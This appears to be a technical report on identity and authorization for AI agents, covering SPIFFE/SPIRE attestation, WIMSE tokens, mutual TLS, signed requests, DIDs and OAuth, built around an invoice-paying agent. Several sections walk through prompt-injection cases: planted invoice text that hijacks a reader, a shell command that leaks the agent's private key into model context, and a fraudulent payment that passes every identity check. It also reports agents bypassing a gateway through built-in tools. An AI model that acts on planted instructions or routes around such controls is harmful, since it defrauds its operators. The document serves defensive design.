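The first part, example.com, is the trust domain, which covers all programs whose credentials come from the same issuer. It looks like a web domain, but nobody has to register it, so the bank can't rely on it until the bank has obtained the issuer's public keys in a trustworthy way. The company chooses the rest of the identifier. In SPIFFE, a credential that contains such an identifier is called an SVID.

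### How SPIRE issues a certificate

SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs credentials, and a helper program on every machine. (The helper's official name is SPIRE Agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.) Before any payer runs, an administrator describes the payers to the server in a registration entry:

```
spire-server entry create \
  -parentID spiffe://example.com/machines/finance \
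  -spiffeID spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-payer \
  -selector k8s:ns:finance \
  -selector k8s:sa:invoice-payer
```

The first line after the command limits the entry to a group of machines, and the second contains the identifier. The last two lines restrict the identifier to programs that run in the Kubernetes namespace finance and under the service account invoice-payer.

SPIRE then gathers and checks evidence about the machine and the program, which is called attestation. Following SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, one payer on a cloud machine gets its certificate like this:

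1. The helper starts on the machine, asks the cloud provider for a document that identifies the machine, and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server checks the document with the cloud provider and may ask for more details, such as the machine's tags. It then gives the helper a certificate of its own.
3. The helper uses this certificate to fetch the registration entries that apply to its machine. A machine outside the finance group never receives the payer's entry.
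4. For each entry, the helper generates a key pair and asks the server to sign a certificate for the public key. It keeps the results in memory.
5. The orchestrator's harness starts a payer in a pod on this machine. The payer's own harness connects to a local socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine, and asks for its identity. It sends no password.
6. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling. It then asks the Kubernetes software on that machine for the process's namespace and service account.
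7. Both match the payer's entry, so the helper hands over the certificate and the private key.
8. Before the certificate expires, the helper obtains a new one and passes it to any payer that is still running. Once a payer has shut down, nobody has to cancel its copy, which stops working at its expiry time.

By default, that time is one hour after issue, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts SPIFFE and Kubernetes. A key stolen from a payer that runs for two minutes could therefore work for almost an hour after the payer has gone, although the company can set a shorter lifetime for each identity.

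This procedure gets around the bootstrap paradox. The payer needs no earlier credential, because the operating system and Kubernetes supply the evidence about it.

The payer also doesn't have to wait for a signature, because the helper already obtained the certificate in step 4. But the helper keeps one certificate for each registration entry, so if both payers run on the same machine, they receive the same certificate and private key. The payment system can then distinguish a payer from a reader, but not one payer from the other. To tell the payers apart, the company would need a registration entry for each pod.

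Attestation is also only as reliable as the facts it checks. Anyone allowed to create pods in the finance namespace and run them under the service account invoice-payer can get a genuine payer certificate. Uber depends on such facts at a much larger scale. Its paper *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE* explains that the company distinguishes its programs mostly by container labels and trusts the software that launches the containers to apply them consistently. That software has to pass attestation too. Certificates let a service on another network check a program's identity, but the company still has to control who writes the labels.

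### Certificates, bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

The certificate in these steps uses X.509, the format that websites use for encrypted connections. SPIFFE also defines two credentials in the form of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short piece of signed text that a program can attach to a request. One is a bearer token called a JWT-SVID. The other is the Workload Identity Token (WIT), which contains a public key and is therefore key-bound. It comes from WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identity for running programs. A WIT for the payer could contain this:

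```json
{
  "sub": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-payer",
  "exp": 1796115900,
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": {
      "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "alg": "ES256",
      "x": "<first half of the public key>",
      "y": "<second half of the public key>"
    }
  }
}
```

The sub field contains the identifier, and exp is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 9:05 on 1 December 2026. The cnf field contains the payer's public key. The issuer signs the whole token, so nobody can replace the key. A JWT-SVID has no cnf field, so anyone who copies one can use it.

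| | X.509 certificate | JWT-SVID | WIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent presents it | When it opens a connection | In each request | In each request |
| Can a thief use a copy without the private key? | No | Yes, until it expires | No |
| Does it still identify the agent behind a proxy? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Can it reveal changes to a request? | Only between the two ends of the connection | No | Yes, if the agent also signs the request's contents |

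The bearer token is the simplest to use, and many existing services accept it. It is a poor choice for a payment system if the payer can use one of the others, because tokens do end up in log files. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), the draft that defines the WIT, requires a program to prove that it holds the private key whenever it uses a WIT.

The Workload Identity Token (WIT) is newer than the X.509 certificate. According to the minutes of the IETF working group's July 2026 meeting, SPIFFE had already adopted the WIT, but the group was still settling details of the draft and hoped to finish before its next meeting. A company that needs an established method now would probably choose X.509 certificates inside its own network.

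Kasselman and colleagues apply these standards to AI agents in their IETF draft. They require each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier, and leave the choice of credential to the operator. Every credential must have an expiry time and may also contain other facts about the agent, such as the attestation evidence. Version 03, of July 2026, was the last under the draft's original name. The IETF's record shows that the WIMSE group has adopted the draft and that draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it.

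### Mutual TLS and signed requests

TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. Normally only the website presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides do. When a payer connects to the payment system, the exchange works like this:

1. The payment system sends its certificate and signs data from this particular exchange with its private key.
2. The payer's harness checks the certificate and the signature, so it knows that it has reached the real payment system.
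3. The harness sends the payer's certificate and signs data from the exchange with the payer's key.
4. The payment system checks that signature, the issuer's signature and the expiry time. It then reads the identifier in the certificate and looks up what invoice-payer may do.
5. Both sides derive keys for encrypting the connection. The payment system can attribute every request on this connection to the identifier it has just checked.

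Companies often put a proxy between the agent and the service, such as a load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines, or an API gateway, which filters them. The proxy usually ends the first TLS connection and opens a second one to the payment system, so the payment system receives the proxy's certificate instead of the payer's. The proxy can pass on the payer's identifier as a line of text, but the payment system then has to trust the proxy, as with forwarded IP addresses.

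If the agent signs each request, its proof can pass through the proxy. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload HTTP-Sig*, define one way to do this. The payer attaches its WIT and signs parts of the request with the matching private key. In simplified form, a payment request looks like this:

```http
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: payments.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
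Content-Digest: sha-256=:<hash of the body>:
Workload-Identity-Token: <the WIT>
Signature-Input: wimse=("@method" "@request-target"
  "content-digest" "workload-identity-token");
  created=1796115720;expires=1796115780;nonce="k7Qz"
Signature: wimse=:<signature>:

{"supplier": "S-117", "amount_eur": 480}
```

The Signature-Input field lists what the signature covers. If a malicious proxy changes 480 to 4800 in the body, the body no longer matches its hash. If the proxy also replaces the hash, signature verification fails.

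Someone could still record the whole request and resend it, and the company would pay the supplier twice. The request therefore expires after 60 seconds and contains a random value (a nonce) that the payment system should accept only once. Kasselman and colleagues warn that signed requests need such protections because, unlike mutual TLS, they aren't tied to one connection. Proxies also sometimes rewrite a request's address. In July, Sheffer told the IETF group that the draft had moved the intended recipient's name into the signature so that it would survive such changes.

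WIMSE's other method is the Workload Proof Token, a small token that the agent signs and attaches to the request. It contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the WIT, and can also contain hashes of other tokens. It isn't limited to web requests, and Kasselman and colleagues mention the messaging system Kafka as one possible use. But none of the contents they list covers the request body, so a proxy might change the amount of a payment without being detected. Signing the request itself therefore seems better for payments.

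The draft by Salowey and Sheffer makes signatures on the payment system's responses optional. When someone asked at the July meeting whether an attacker could remove them, Sheffer said that depends on how the operator configures the system. If the payer's harness accepts unsigned responses, a proxy can strip the signature from a "payment refused" response and change the response to "payment scheduled".

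The company can use mutual TLS and signed requests together, and it has little reason not to for the two payers. The 38 readers may not need signatures if they connect to the invoice system without a proxy.

### Keeping the private key away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must have no access to credentials matters more once an agent has a private key, because an attacker who obtains the key can sign any request. Yaron Sheffer, who is also working on the request-signing draft, asked for an explicit rule in his 3 June 2026 review of Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and version 03 contains one. Bu (2026) includes his review in a reply on the working group's mailing list, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, and suggests treating the model's output as untrusted input. A separate component would hold the keys and receive narrow requests from the model's side,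 which it could refuse.

In an agent that pays suppliers, the model could return only a supplier number and an amount. The signing component checks both against the accounts, builds the web request, and signs it. The model cannot request a signature on any other text.

SPIRE makes it easy to expose an agent's private key by running the agent's shell commands in its own pod. The helper's local socket requires no password, and Uber describes it as an unauthenticated interface. The helper recognises callers by facts such as their namespace and service account. Suppose a payer also had a shell tool whose commands ran inside its pod. A line planted in an invoice could get the model to request a command that connects to the socket. Because the command would run under the payer's namespace and service account, the helper would return the private key, and the harness would add the command's output,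 including the key, to the model's context.

The company can prevent this by running shell commands in a separate container that can't reach the socket, or by making the registration entry match only the harness's container. For further protection, Kasselman and colleagues recommend, but don't require, using security chips or isolated areas of a processor where available. These can sign with a key without releasing it, but an attacker who controls the harness could still use the hardware to sign a false payment.

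### How many credentials a second

The invoice run needs 41 certificates at most, which is no load at all. A large platform is a different matter. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Nothing suggests that those agents live for only two minutes, but if they did, the platform would have to replace all of them every 120 seconds:

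30,000 agents ÷ 120 seconds = 250 new agents per second

If each agent got its own credential, that would be 21.6 million credentials a day.

SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* gives no issuing rate to compare this with. It recommends server sizes based on the number of registered programs and machines. The figures come from a test environment, and it describes them as order-of-magnitude guidelines. For 10,000 programs on 5,000 machines, it recommends eight servers with 16 processor cores each. If each program ran on one machine and renewed its certificate about once an hour, those servers would issue only about three certificates a second. They could issue more, but the low rate shows that the guide was written for a very different use.

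According to SPIFFE, the database is the usual bottleneck, because every helper contacts the server every five seconds and each contact triggers relatively expensive checks. SPIFFE also lists bearer tokens, which the server has to sign on demand, and frequent changes to registration entries as factors. Computing the signatures is unlikely to be the problem, since one modern processor core can compute thousands of them per second.

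The load therefore depends mostly on what the company registers. Suppose the 30,000 agents run on 1,000 machines and have three roles:

| | One entry per role | One entry per agent |
|---|---|---|
| New registration entries | Almost none | 250 per second |
| Entries to delete | Almost none | 250 per second |
| Certificates to sign | About 3,000 per hour, or fewer than one per second | At least 250 per second |
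| Wait for a new agent's identity | Almost none | Up to about 5 seconds, or longer under load |
| Can a service tell two payers apart by certificate? | Not if they share a machine | Yes |

The certificate figure for roles assumes that every machine holds all three certificates and renews them hourly. A five-second wait would take up 4% of an agent's two-minute lifetime, which is tolerable. But a design that writes and deletes 500 database entries a second needs testing before anyone relies on it.

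Uber's experience supports using role entries at very large scale. It ran SPIRE for 4,500 services on more than 250,000 machines across four clouds. As the system grew, its engineers had to change the software to spread reads over several copies of the database and limit how many certificates each helper keeps in memory. The certificate limit let them register about 2.5 times as many programs for a group of machines and reduced the servers' processor use by 40%. But Uber gives identities to services, distinguished by name, environment and launching platform, so its figures don't show that SPIRE could register 250 separate agents every second.

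In *Workload Authorization Grant*, Carleton (2026) of Anthropic proposes a way for platforms that host many agents for each customer to avoid registering each agent at the service it calls. The platform gives every agent an identifier that it never reuses and signs a token for that agent. A service's authorization server is configured once to trust the platform's signing key and can then accept tokens for agents it has no record of. At 250 agents a second, the platform would mainly have to compute signatures, which is relatively easy. However, the service depends on the platform to describe its own agents correctly. The draft is an individual proposal from August 2026, so few services are likely to support it yet.

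### Agents from other organisations

So far, the company has issued all the credentials itself. For an agent to use them at the bank, the bank needs the public keys of the company's issuer. In SPIFFE federation, the bank's server fetches those keys from a URL that it has authenticated. This works well for two organisations that already do business with each other, but if they are strangers, the bank still has to learn where to find the keys and whether to trust them. In July, the IETF group discussed a proposal for finding a trust domain's keys automatically.

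Decentralized identifiers, or DIDs, start from the opposite assumption, that the two sides share no issuer. A DID is an identifier whose owner can publish its public keys without belonging to anyone else's trust domain. A supplier's billing agent could have this one:

```
did:web:billing.supplier.example
```

The word after the first colon is the method, which determines how others find the keys. With the web method, they fetch a file from the supplier's website. Other methods use a blockchain. With the key method, the identifier is an encoded public key, so there is nothing to fetch.

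A DID shows only that an agent controls a key. A verifiable credential adds a signed statement about the DID's owner, and the signer can be anyone. Suppose the billing agent contacts the company's orchestrator and asks for a change of bank details. The check could go like this:

1. The billing agent sends its DID.
2. The orchestrator's harness looks up the public key for that DID.
3. The harness sends a random number, and the billing agent signs it with its private key.
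4. The billing agent sends a verifiable credential in which a trade register states that this DID belongs to the supplier with a certain registration number.
5. The harness checks the register's signature, the expiry date and whether the register has withdrawn the credential.
6. It compares the registration number with the one in the company's accounts.

An agent can collect statements from several issuers under one identifier. For example, a trade register could confirm who owns the agent, and an auditor could confirm that it has been tested. With ordinary certificates, the organisation that issues the identifier usually also makes the statements about it.

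But DIDs don't remove the need to trust an issuer. Anyone can create a DID and sign a credential for it, so the company still has to decide whether to trust the trade register. And with the web method, someone who takes over the supplier's domain can publish a new key there, just as with the URLs of OAuth clients. The credential might make this worse, because it is issued for the DID rather than the key, so it still appears valid for the new owner until the register withdraws it.

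The harness has to carry out these checks, because a supplier's message could mislead the model into treating a bad signature as valid.

DIDs suit the supplier's long-lived billing agent better than the company's two-minute sub-agents. A blockchain method would require 10,000 new registrations a year for the invoice run, and each could take a noticeable part of an agent's life. The key method needs no registration, and the orchestrator could sign a short-lived credential that links the identifier to a payer. But the company would then be running its own issuer again, and SPIFFE does that job inside the company's network with more mature software.

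### Are agents just workloads?

A workload is a running program together with the resources it uses, and SPIFFE and WIMSE are standards for identifying workloads. Kasselman and colleagues argue that an agent is a workload that calls a language model. Jeff Lombardo, a co-author of their draft, writes in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that existing standards already work at enormous scale, yet new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and credential lifecycles. He thinks the industry has "an assembly gap", not a lack of standards. According to the minutes in Stride and Richer (2026), *WIMSE Interim*, Pieter Kasselman said at a meeting in June that AI is software and that nobody is starting from scratch.

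This seems right for the invoice run, because the company wrote the harness, owns the cluster and can register each role. The SPIRE steps would be the same if the payer used a fixed set of rules instead of a language model.

Sheffer supports the draft, but his review contains the best objection to applying it everywhere. He writes that the model suits programs that an organisation builds, runs and attests itself, but is much less suited to agents bought or rented from a vendor, because the customer may be unable to attest them, give them credentials or control their lifecycle. If the company rented its invoice readers from another firm, its SPIRE helper would have no machine to run on. At the July meeting of the IETF group, one participant doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret counts as one. Another opposed adopting the draft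 at that stage because he thought it conflated definitions.

The draft's supporters can answer that the vendor's platform can attest the agent instead. In June they pointed to OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, a data company, which all document how to connect workload identities to their services. Carleton's proposal goes further in this direction. Yaroslav Rosomakho, another co-author, said that SPIFFE won't suit every platform and that agents on a user's own device may need other evidence, such as data from the software companies use to manage laptops. These are reasonable answers, but they change what the certificate means. The company would be relying on the vendor's statement about the agent, and would have checked only that the statement came from the vendor.

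A second criticism concerns how the draft's parts fit together. Sheffer said in June that it felt like a "shopping list of standards". In his review, he asks when a WIMSE identity is enough by itself and when an agent also needs an OAuth token. He suggests using the identity alone for calls within one organisation that involve no delegation, and adding OAuth only where an agent has to show whose authority it is using. Kasselman agreed that the draft should be more specific but wanted companies to be able to use the authorization systems they already have. Sheffer's rule would help builders. Under it, a reader that checks invoices on the company's own behalf would need only a certificate, while a reader that works for the clerk would also need a token.

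More fundamentally, identity standards don't cover behaviour. An ordinary server program does roughly the same thing every day, so if the payment system knows which program is calling, it has a good idea of what to expect. An agent's next request, however, depends on the text in its context. SPIRE can check the machine, the namespace and even the container image, but these checks don't cover the invoice that the model is about to read. The model itself often runs on another company's servers, where SPIRE can't examine it either.

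Kasselman and colleagues treat authentication as one layer, with authorization and monitoring above it, and they want services to reduce an agent's access when a warning arrives. Sheffer also wants fresher evidence, such as a new attestation result attached to individual requests. Participants at the July meeting discussed a proposal to carry such evidence past proxies in two new request headers, and raised doubts about whether it was secure and practical. Fresh evidence could reveal that someone had replaced the harness since the last check, but not that an unchanged harness was now working from a malicious invoice.

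The critics are right that a certificate doesn't show what an agent's model will output. That limitation is a good reason not to give an agent broad access merely because its certificate is valid. But it doesn't justify inventing a new kind of identity for agents, because a new identifier format wouldn't make the output any easier to predict.

Builders also need to check what a certificate identifies. In many Kubernetes clusters, a small proxy beside each program handles mutual TLS for it. The certificate then belongs to the proxy or the pod, and every program that sends requests through that proxy appears under the same identifier. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described a related problem where sub-agents use their orchestrator's credentials, so every request looks as if the orchestrator sent it. Lombardo asked how this could happen with key-bound credentials. It can't happen if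 the key stays in the orchestrator's harness and that harness doesn't sign for others. But if the sub-agents run inside the same harness, they can all have it sign with the same key.

Suppose the company avoids all these mistakes and gives each payer its own pod, key and certificate. A supplier's invoice contains an instruction planted by a fraudster, and the model in one payer generates a request to send €480 to the fraudster's account. The harness signs the request with the correct key. The certificate is valid, the proxy passes the request on unchanged, and the payment is below the €500 limit. The payment system correctly identifies which payer sent the request, and schedules the payment unless something also checks the account number.

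## Choosing among labels, addresses and certificates

The three schemes can only stop other programs from posing as the payer, so they can't stop a payment that the genuine payer requests after its model has read a malicious invoice. Each scheme can be fooled in different ways, and four incidents in the invoice run show most of the differences.

### A reader claims to be a payer

Suppose text planted in an invoice takes over a reader, which then sends the payment system a request under the name invoice-payer. If the payment system checks only that name, it accepts the request. Pod labels, certificates and a list of the payers' pod addresses would each block the reader, because it can't change any of them by sending a different name. An outside bank that checks only the company's public address can't detect the false name.

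Labels and certificates both fail against someone who can create pods. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create pods in a namespace can run one under any service account in that namespace, and that boundaries within a namespace are weak.

The company would gain more by moving the payers to a namespace where only the orchestrator's harness may create pods. The network rule then has to match both that namespace and the label. It should identify the namespace by the label Kubernetes sets to the namespace's name, since anyone who can edit a namespace's other labels might use them to get past the rule.

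### A new agent gets a finished agent's address

If a reading agent is given the IP address of a payment agent that has finished, it can get past an allowlist that is out of date. A payment system that checks certificates rejects it, because its certificate identifies it as a reading agent whatever its address.

Pod labels are usually reliable too. To show how an outdated cache can defeat them, Sun and Kohavi set up a server that accepted one client and refused another, and ran 15 pods of the permitted client. Then they cut the server's machine off from the Kubernetes API server, shut down the permitted pods, and restarted the forbidden client until one of its pods received an address that a permitted pod had used. Because its cache was out of date, the server's machine let that pod connect.

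Cilium's developers accepted the finding but explained that the attack needs an unusual combination of circumstances. In Cilium's default networking mode, every packet carries the sender's number, and the attack never worked against rules for incoming traffic. Since version 1.15, Cilium's WireGuard encryption has carried the number as well. The attack is still possible in clusters that use neither, while a machine can't reach the API server. If the company also turns on Cilium's certificate check, the mistake can last only until a certificate expires, by default after 30 minutes, which is still 15 times as long as a payer runs.

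A new agent can reuse an old agent's name, just as it can reuse an address. Kubernetes warns that someone who creates a user account with a deleted user's name can inherit the deleted user's rights. Google Cloud avoids this by giving each agent on its platform a SPIFFE identifier that comes from the deployed agent's ID, not its display name, according to its *Agent Identity overview*. A replacement with the same name and code therefore gets a new identifier and can't use the old permissions, which stay in the policy until an administrator removes them.

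### A thief copies a credential from a log

A thief who finds the label `role: invoice-payer` in a log gains nothing, because they still can't attach it to a pod. A thief needs the private key to use a stolen certificate, but can use a stolen bearer token without one. An IP allowlist would stop a thief on another network, but not a hijacked reader agent behind the company's own gateway.

It is hard to say how often agents leak credentials this way. Two studies looked at skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills from one marketplace and found security problems in 520 of them. Debug output caused 73.5% of these problems, because agent frameworks pass the model whatever a skill prints. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*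 (2026) searched another registry and flagged about 5% of its skills for possibly printing a credential. But a full check of the 433 cases with the strongest signs found only 22 real secrets.

The second study's figure of 22 is probably too low because it was based only on reading the code, while the first study also involved running it, which could catch secrets that appear at run time. Leaky skills still seem fairly rare. But if the invoice run used one, all 40 sub-agents could leak a token on every run, which is a good reason to use key-bound tokens for payments.

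Google Cloud binds its agents' access tokens to their certificates by default. The certificates last 24 hours, even if an agent runs for only two minutes, but a copied token doesn't work without the certificate's private key. Operators can turn this protection off. In Debian's *_agent_identity_utils.py*, a file from Google's authentication library, the error message for a missing certificate includes instructions for falling back to unbound tokens. An engineer with a stalled invoice run may well follow them, so the payment system should reject unbound tokens itself.

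To catch a resent copy of a signed request, the payment system should check the request's random value rather than the token's ID. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* allows two instances on one machine to receive a token with the same ID, so a check on the ID could mistake the second instance's first payment for a resent copy.

### A request reaches the bank through a gateway

The company's pod labels don't leave its cluster. If the bank also uses Cilium, Cilium normally gives the incoming request a reserved identity called "world", which covers everything outside the bank's cluster. In one routing mode, though, the request gets the identity "remote-node" if one of the bank's machines forwards it to another. According to Cilium's documentation, such a request matches rules meant to admit the cluster itself, so the bank might treat an outside request as if it came from one of its own programs.

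Behind a gateway, an IP allowlist or mutual TLS identifies only the company, but a token in the request can still identify the payer. *Inbound*, from the documentation for the axess authentication library, recommends JWT-SVIDs for networks where a load balancer drops client certificates. But a JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so using one would solve the gateway problem but expose the company to the risk of token theft.

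Signed requests avoid that trade-off. Google Cloud's agents use mutual TLS up to Google Cloud's gateway and DPoP beyond it. With DPoP, an OAuth method, the sender signs a new proof for each request. The bank still needs the issuer's public keys to check the signatures.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who vouches for the identity? | What does forging it take? | Does it separate instances? | Does it work across organisations? | What does it cost to run? |
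|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name in a request | The sender | Typing the name | Only if every sender is honest | Yes, but it proves nothing | Almost nothing |
| Pod label | Whoever may create or edit pods | Permission to create or edit a pod | Rarely, since labels usually mark groups | No | A networking add-on and a few rules |
| IP address | The network | Control of a listed address, or of a program behind the same gateway | Only inside the cluster, until another pod gets the address | Yes, for a company as a whole | Little for fixed addresses, constant updates for pods |
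| URL | The domain's owner | Control of the domain, or of the client's key or redirect address | Not normally | Yes | A domain and a published document |
| Bearer token | An issuer | A copy of the token | If each instance gets its own | Yes, if the other side trusts the issuer | An issuer |
| Certificate or key-bound token | An issuer, usually after attestation | The private key, or a pod that passes attestation | If each instance gets its own | Yes, if the other side trusts the issuer | An issuer, a helper on each machine, and software that can use keys |

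Most of the work of using certificates is in the initial setup. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) says that after this setup, one engineer can use SPIRE to manage thousands of certificates through a few configuration objects. That sounds plausible, but the agents then depend on SPIRE to start. Istio's *SPIRE*, a guide to using SPIRE with Istio's network proxies, warns that a gateway will wait forever if SPIRE's helper isn't ready. An agent that should finish in two minutes needs a time limit on that wait and an alert when the limit is reached.

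### How the schemes work together

In practice, a company can use a label to decide which certificate an agent gets. Istio's guide does this with a SPIRE add-on called the Controller Manager, which watches for new pods and registers those with a certain label. For the payers, the configuration could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: spire.spiffe.io/v1alpha1
kind: ClusterSPIFFEID
metadata:
  name: invoice-payers
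spec:
  spiffeIDTemplate: "spiffe://{{ .TrustDomain }}/finance/invoice-payer"
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: invoice-payer
  workloadSelectorTemplates:
    - "k8s:ns:finance"
    - "k8s:sa:invoice-payer"
```

A payment then involves all three schemes:

1. The orchestrator's harness creates a pod with the label role: invoice-payer and the matching service account.
2. The Controller Manager sees the label and creates a registration entry for this pod.
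3. SPIRE's helper attests the payer and gives it a certificate.
4. The payer's harness looks up the payment system's address by name and connects to it. Cilium drops the connection if the pod doesn't have a permitted label.
5. The payer and the payment system authenticate each other with their certificates.
6. The payment system reads the role in the payer's identifier and applies the rule for that role.

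The address only has to lead to the payment system, so it can change. The add-on creates an entry for every pod, which gives each payer its own key but brings back the database load of registering agents individually.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) is a useful check on this design because it includes its own example of an invoice agent. The coalition is an industry project, and the guidance has contributors from Google, IBM, Amazon and other companies. The coalition recommends SPIFFE credentials, short-lived OAuth tokens or DIDs as the default for agents created at run time. It accepts API keys only for old or low-risk systems, and it advises that the riskiest agents should keep their keys in secure hardware.

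The guidance supports keeping identity separate from permission. In its sample rule, the payment system checks the agent's role, the user's role, the amount and whether the supplier is on an approved list. The role is a label that groups callers, but it comes from a signed token. A sample policy in Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* groups callers even more broadly, using a single pattern to deny every agent in an organisation the right to delete storage buckets.

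The coalition requires checks at every step, including at the payment system, so it would object to relying on one check at the gateway. It also wants gateways to replace the agent's token with a narrower one instead of forwarding the original. If the new token isn't bound to the payer's key, the bank has to rely on the gateway to identify the caller.

The guidance is less consistent about how finely to identify agents. It recommends a separate identity for each running instance, yet its sample SPIFFE identifier ends in `roles/invoice-agent`, which every copy of the agent would share. It also lets a "crew" of collaborating agents share a service account, although the first phase of its rollout plan eliminates shared accounts. The company therefore can't use the document to decide whether to have separate payer identities.

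### Which scheme to use where

If all 41 agents run in one process, the harness should keep its own record of each instance's role and check tool calls against it. The process needs one credential for external systems. Separate certificates for the sub-agents aren't worth the effort here, because an attacker who takes over the process can use every key in it. If the payment system has to distinguish payers from readers, the payers should first move to their own pods.

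In one cluster, the company can start with pod labels and network rules. These are enough for the 38 readers if only trusted software creates pods and Cilium puts the sender's number in each packet. The coalition wants attestation and short-lived credentials even for agents that only read sensitive data. That is sensible if the company already runs SPIRE, but installing SPIRE just for the readers seems excessive.

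Certificates make more sense for the paying agents, because the payment system needs the caller's role to apply the right limit. For a small trial, two payment addresses with separate limits would take less work. Issuing certificates should be quick enough for short-lived agents, although *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol, claims that X.509 certificates take too long to issue. SPIRE can obtain a role's certificate before the agent starts, and even separate registration should usually take only seconds.

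Certificates become much more attractive when one owner uses several clouds, because pod labels and addresses are of little use between clouds. SPIRE can check machines in each cloud and issue identities under one trust domain. It can also connect to services that don't use SPIFFE. Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager* includes a component that lets outside services verify SPIRE's tokens through OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* (2026) covers linking SPIFFE identities on Google Cloud to Entra, Microsoft's identity service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

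Even then, the company should keep some network rules. NIST's *ZTA Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications in Multi-Location Environments* (2023) recommends combining broad, fairly static network rules with detailed rules based on identity, and describes the combination as safer than either alone. If all the agents run on one cloud and only read a few files on another, a shared SPIRE system probably isn't worth building. The first cloud's own agent identities are enough if the second cloud accepts them.

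Separate organisations can't attest each other's machines, an objection that South also makes to SPIFFE. If a company is a bank's regular customer, registering the company's URL or public key with the bank once solves most of the problem, because the company's gateway can then sign every request. Certificates for individual agents add little if the bank holds the company responsible for all of them, though the company still needs its own record of which paying agent acted. An agent could in principle log in to the bank's OAuth server with a SPIFFE credential, but the IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026) is still a draft.

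The coalition recommends checking signed, short-lived claims on each request between strangers and limiting unknown agents to safe actions such as reading. A supplier that only publishes its price list can instead let agents identify themselves by name and limit how many requests each address may send, because an attacker would gain nothing by giving a false name.

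## Limiting which tools an agent may use

The fraudster's €480 payment passes every identity check because the genuine payer requests it. To stop such a payment, the company has to limit what a payer may do and enforce that limit where the model can't change it.

### Where to enforce a limit

A tool call goes from the model to the harness, often on through a gateway, and then to the service. The company can set a limit at any of these points, or in the token attached to the request:

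| Where | What the limit could be | How a request could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools shown to the model | The reader's list has no payment tool | The model requests the tool by a name it found in an invoice, and the harness runs it anyway |
| Harness | The harness runs only the tools on its record for this instance | An attacker takes over the harness, or the agent's shell tool connects to the payment system directly |
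| Gateway | The gateway refuses payments above €500 | The agent reaches the payment system by another route |
| Token | The token permits payments to one supplier | The payment system doesn't check the token's contents |
| Service | The payment system pays only accounts on file | Someone has put a false account on file |

The table omits the prompt because an instruction to the model doesn't enforce a limit. If the payer's prompt forbids payments above €500, a supplier can write in an invoice that the finance department has lifted this limit, and the model may act on that claim.

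In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested how often 15 models resist such text in eight attack scenarios. The scenarios come from an earlier study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Kodathala ran each scenario five times per model and counted a scenario as failed if the model requested the dangerous tool call even once. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in four, and two others refused in three. In a separate test, Kodathala hid an instruction to leak data among harmless log entries. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused when the log was about 500 tokens long (a few hundred words), but tried to leak the data in all three longer versions.

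Podala Narasimha concludes that "the model is not a security boundary" and that every control must still work if an attacker fully controls the agent. The harness has to enforce the limit, but leaving the payment tool off a reader's tool list is still worthwhile because it gives the model fewer chances to choose the wrong tool by accident.

A gateway can enforce rules for many agents at once, but only on the calls that reach it. When Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to a gateway and left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools, and the gateway never received a request. The paper offers three remedies:

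- A program scans the runtime's configuration and reports overlapping tools.
- The agent runs on a network whose only way out is the gateway.
- The gateway keeps all the secrets and adds the right one to a call only after approving it.

Kodathala considers the last one the strongest, because a call that takes another route then has no credential.

A check in the service itself applies to every call, however the call gets there. Podala Narasimha makes this argument for Kubernetes, where a rule in the API server still applies if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the gateway. The company should therefore put the payment limit in its own payment system. If a bank runs the payment system and offers no such setting, the gateway is the last place the company can enforce the limit.

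### One payment through OAuth

OAuth, the standard for issuing limited access tokens, puts part of the limit in the token. If the agent works for the clerk, she signs in at the authorization server and approves the access in her browser. Nobody has to sign in if the agent works for the company, and the authorization server looks up what the agent may do. In both cases, Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to authenticate with a credential such as its certificate.

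If the clerk has approved the run, a payment could go like this:

1. The payer's harness authenticates to the authorization server and asks for permission to schedule payments at payments.example.com.
2. The server checks the clerk's approval and its own rules for payers, and returns a signed token.
3. The model returns a request to pay €480 for a certain invoice.
4. The harness attaches the token and sends the request to the payment system.
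5. The payment system checks the token, and then checks whether the token covers this request.

The token's contents could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-payer",
  "sub": "clerk-204",
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:schedule",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<hash of the payer's public key>" },
  "iat": 1796115720,
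  "exp": 1796115840,
  "jti": "9b1f6c2e"
}
```

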